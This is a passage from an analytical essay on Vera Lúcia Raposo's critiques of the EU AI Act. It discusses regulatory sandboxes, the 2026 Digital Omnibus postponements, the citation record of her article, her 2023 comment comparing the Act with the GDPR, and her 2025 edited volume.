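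Neither prediction has been properly tested, since the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Europe's weak position in AI, which Graux and colleagues mention, cannot result from companies complying with rules that do not yet apply, though uncertainty about those rules may have put off investors. The recitals of the 2026 regulation state that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected", which officially supports part of Raposo's argument. But they attribute this to missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and they give no figures.

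Other critics thought the Draft Act placed too few obligations on developers. *Regulating AI in Europe* (Edwards, 2022), an expert opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, appeared thirteen days after *Ex machina*. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, argues that the Draft Act gave the people affected by AI no rights and almost no role, which she finds incompatible with a law meant to protect fundamental rights. She also objects to treating AI as a finished product, because a system passes between many parties and someone far from the original developer may create the risk. She wants everyone in that chain to have duties, and a system's effects on fundamental rights to be assessed before it is used.

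Edwards and Raposo agree about redress but differ over duties before sale. Edwards would add some, while Raposo worries about the total. A law could in principle satisfy both by reducing overlapping procedures and giving people who are harmed better remedies, but the EU has not consistently done this. The 2024 text came closer to Edwards's position by including impact assessments for some deployers and the rights in Articles 85 and 86. The 2026 amendments addressed some of Raposo's concerns about procedures, after the Commission had dropped the liability proposal.

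Raposo makes her best argument in a more recent article, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on Verfassungsblog on 1 September 2026. She argues that complicated rules do not protect rights better, because authorities apply them inconsistently and the companies with the most lawyers cope best. This seems right, but it is an argument for clearer duties, and an employer's duty to explain a rejection is not especially complicated.

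### Sandboxes

Raposo liked the idea of regulatory sandboxes in 2021 but wondered whether their conditions were too strict. The Draft Act let member states decide whether to set one up, while the final AI Act requires each to have at least one. The sandboxes' aims, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 139*, include giving companies more legal certainty and helping authorities learn about new risks.

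A company may still decide that a sandbox is not worth the trouble. Ahern (2025) points out that participants must obey all the usual rules, may worry about confidentiality, and do not gain the presumption of conformity that following harmonised standards would give them. Participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith are safe from administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. Genicot (2025) doubts that the AI Act can restrict the powers of authorities acting under other laws, so even the protection from fines may be incomplete.

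The sandbox's one real attraction for the cancer software is Article 59. It lets participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes if they are developing AI in the public interest, which expressly includes detecting and diagnosing disease. Raposo objects that it is unclear how this rule relates to the GDPR's own test for reusing data. A company that enters the sandbox for legal certainty might therefore remain unsure whether it can rely on the main benefit.

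The 2026 regulation adds an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, with priority for smaller companies. Raposo welcomes sandboxes in principle, but notes that the EU's data protection authorities had criticised the proposal for not expressly requiring their involvement. Under the final recitals, which partly address this criticism, the relevant authorities should take part when a sandbox project uses personal data. The regulation also allows makers of AI medical devices to test their products in real conditions outside a sandbox, subject to safeguards and medical device law.

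### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It replaced the dates as follows.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
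|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Smaller companies can also use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. The legislators extended several of these concessions to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

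The stated reasons for the amendments only partly match Raposo's criticisms. Like her 2021 post, the recitals mention overlapping laws, duplicated paperwork and the need to support innovation. They attribute the amendments to experience with the Act and to consultations, and by then many others had made the same complaints. The main reason for the delay, which her post does not raise, is that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. The legislators also did not revive the liability proposal when they amended the Act.

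Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that a company waiting for a standard in 2026 may still be waiting when the new deadline arrives. That judgement is somewhat harsh, because the Commission's power to set aside duplicate duties could matter a good deal to makers of medical devices. But the Commission has until August 2027 to use it, which would leave manufacturers one year to adapt before their own deadline.

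## How the article has been cited and how Raposo's view developed

### Citations

Crossref, the organisation through which most academic publishers register their articles, counted 22 works citing *Ex machina* in a record indexed on 31 March 2026. The article was then four years old, so it had averaged five to six citations a year, which seems modest for a subject on which lawyers have written so much.

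The true number of citations is probably higher. Crossref counts a citation only if the citing publisher has registered its references and Crossref has matched the reference to the article. Some law journals keep their references in footnotes and never register them, and Crossref also misses blog posts and many policy papers and theses. Google Scholar usually gives higher figures because it searches the web for such texts, though it sometimes counts the same work twice. Scopus and Web of Science count citations only from selected publications.

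At least one of the works that cite the article is Raposo's own, the closing chapter of a book she edited in 2025. The citation total does not show how many of the others discuss her argument. Legal writers often list several articles in one footnote to show that a debate exists, and Crossref counts such a mention the same as a ten-page reply. The total also does not measure influence on legislators. The AI Act's procedure for correcting a wrong classification resembles what Raposo had asked for, but this is not evidence that anyone who drafted it had her work in mind.

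*Ex machina* may have lost some readers because of when it appeared. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had posted their general critique of the Draft Act on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, on 2 August 2021, more than seven months earlier, so anyone who needed a reference for the draft's weaknesses could already cite theirs.

### From the article to the 2023 comment

Raposo returned to the Draft Act several times while the Parliament and the member states were negotiating. Her conference paper "Houston, We Have a Problem" came out later in 2022, and she gave the Oslo talk on 26 October. According to the University of Oslo's summary, she still thought that the draft did not properly safeguard the rights of people affected by AI, although the Commission had proposed its two directives on compensation a month earlier. She also thought that some of the draft's requirements were difficult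 to meet. These are not named in the summary, but an obvious candidate is the rule that training data be free of errors, which the legislators later softened.

Raposo's tone became sharper in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Rights and Technological Development* (2023), a short comment published by the World Association for Medical Law. She wrote it when people expected the Act's final text at the end of that year. She writes that the EU seems determined to create "another megalomaniac law", and she fears that the Act will become a "hyper-regulation", with rules on practically everything, too much bureaucracy, "absurd prohibitions" and very heavy sanctions.

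Yet she also calls a legal framework for AI "an absolute need" and the draft a worthy effort. She approved of the aims and doubted the means in 2021 and 2022 too, and this is the most stable part of her view. In the comment, she also explains her doubts. She argues that the more ambitious a law is, the more imperfect it will be, and that this one was ambitious in scope and detail, in a field that was still very new.

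The law did grow, from the draft's 85 articles to 113, but some of the additions made it less burdensome. Raposo asks whether a researcher, a manufacturer or an entrepreneur could cope with so many simultaneous and possibly conflicting demands. The Draft Act had no express exemption for research, whereas Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most development work before a product reaches the market. A university laboratory can therefore build a program that reads scans for a study without following the Act, but a start-up that later sells the program must follow it.

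The "absurd prohibitions" are harder to assess because Raposo does not say which ones she means. The Draft Act had only four bans, and in 2021 she had pointed out how much the ban on live facial recognition did not cover. In 2023, Members of the European Parliament were pressing for a much wider ban. She may have had this in mind, since her article from the same year on police use of facial recognition defends the technology.

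Her prediction about industry is somewhat milder than in 2021, when she guessed that Europe might end up without a real AI industry. In the comment she expects research, manufacture and sales to suffer "a hard blow, especially in the early days", which leaves room for recovery. She still sees little encouragement for start-ups apart from sandboxes and the measures for small and medium-sized providers. In the Draft Act, those measures included priority access to the sandboxes and lower fees for conformity assessments.

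She also mentions that the law would have effects outside Europe. It applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to some whose systems' output is used there. This weakens her argument about competition a little, because a Chinese company selling diagnostic software to a Portuguese hospital has the same duties as a Portuguese company. European companies are at a disadvantage mainly if they must follow EU rules at home while their rivals grow in markets without them.

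### The parallel with the GDPR

In her 2021 post, Raposo wrote that the GDPR inspired the Draft Act's structure. In the 2023 comment, she uses the GDPR as a warning. She argues that it makes the strictest possible demands, in more detail than any comparable law in the world. In her view, it greatly hindered innovation, especially innovation that depends on data, and still left many flaws in the protection of individual rights.

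Raposo's 2021 comparison with the White Paper suggested that the Draft Act gave more weight to human rights and that Europe might become less competitive as a result. By 2023 she thought that Europe might lose competitiveness and gain little protection for those rights. She rejects the criticism that the draft was too friendly to business and says that it favoured rights, but she argues that a law can be intended to favour rights and still fail to protect them in practice.

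She gives no figures for the GDPR's cost, and her parallel with the AI Act is weaker on cost than she implies. The GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, including a dentist with a list of patients. The AI Act's heavy duties apply mainly to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be a small part of the AI market. The parallel is close for a start-up that makes medical software, since it must obey both laws and the Medical Devices Regulation. Her audience of medical lawyers would have had such companies in mind. But "rules on practically everything" is an exaggeration for most other AI developers.

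Raposo's parallel with the GDPR is stronger on rights than she makes it. The GDPR gives people the right to see their data, have it corrected or erased, complain to an authority and claim compensation, while the Draft Act gave people affected by AI none of these rights. If the GDPR has left many flaws in the protection of individuals even with these rights, a law without them would probably have left more.

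That argument would have led back to her 2021 criticism that people harmed by AI could barely obtain redress. The comment does not mention redress, the definition of AI or wrong classifications. It is short, so these omissions don't necessarily mean that she had changed her mind, but they make her complaint less precise. "Hyper-regulation" covers every rule, including rules that only produce paperwork and rules that would help a rejected job applicant find out what happened. A law can fail to protect people because it has too many of the first kind or too few of the second, and these problems have different remedies.

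In 2023 Raposo only feared that more rules would not bring more protection. Her September 2026 Verfassungsblog article is more persuasive on this point because she explains how the protection fails.

### The 2025 volume

Once the law was final, Raposo edited a book about it, *The European Artificial Intelligence Act: Promises and Perils?*, which Springer published in October 2025 in its Law, Governance and Technology Series. The book is about 589 pages long, compared with 22 for the article. Other scholars wrote most of its 20 chapters, so its criticisms are not necessarily hers.

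Many of the chapters cover subjects that Raposo had raised in a sentence or two in 2021. The definition of AI, the prohibited practices, the high-risk systems and the sandboxes each have a chapter. Three more chapters deal with other EU laws. Two of them cover overlaps with the GDPR and the Medical Devices Regulation, which she had named in her first post, and the third adds consumer protection, with emotional AI as its main case. No chapter title mentions compensation or general-purpose models, though chapters with broader titles may discuss them.

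The largest addition is a part on other jurisdictions, with chapters on the United Kingdom, China, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. Her 2021 post had treated China mainly as a competitor that Europe might fail to catch, whereas this part compares its law with that of other jurisdictions. Three of the five jurisdictions are Asian, probably in part because she taught in Macau for seven years and has worked part-time for a centre for medical ethics and law at the University of Hong Kong. Her claim about over-regulation needed such a comparison, because whether European rules are excessive depends partly on what a developer would face elsewhere. The chapter on the United States describes its law as a "patchwork", which can also be costly for developers.

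The volume also includes *Appraising the Institutional Framework of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, in which Malik and Solaiman (2025) find overlapping roles and unclear mandates among the main institutions that apply the Act, including the Commission. Raposo had complained in 2021 about overlapping laws, and their finding extends that complaint to the authorities that apply them. A company that knows which rules apply may still not know whose interpretation counts. Malik and Solaiman also argue that the Act, by adopting the product-safety model, risks inheriting that model's limitations and may not be able to handle challenges peculiar to AI. Raposo's early texts dwell more on the burden the model places on developers.

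Raposo's closing chapter, "Reflections on the AI Act – Brussels, do we have a problem?", is the only one in the part headed "Conclusive notes". Its title rephrases the title of her 2022 conference paper as a question, which may be just a joke for readers who remember the earlier title.

The publisher presents the book as one of the first detailed studies of the AI Act "in its final form". The Act's text changed nine months later, when the amendments of July 2026 took effect.
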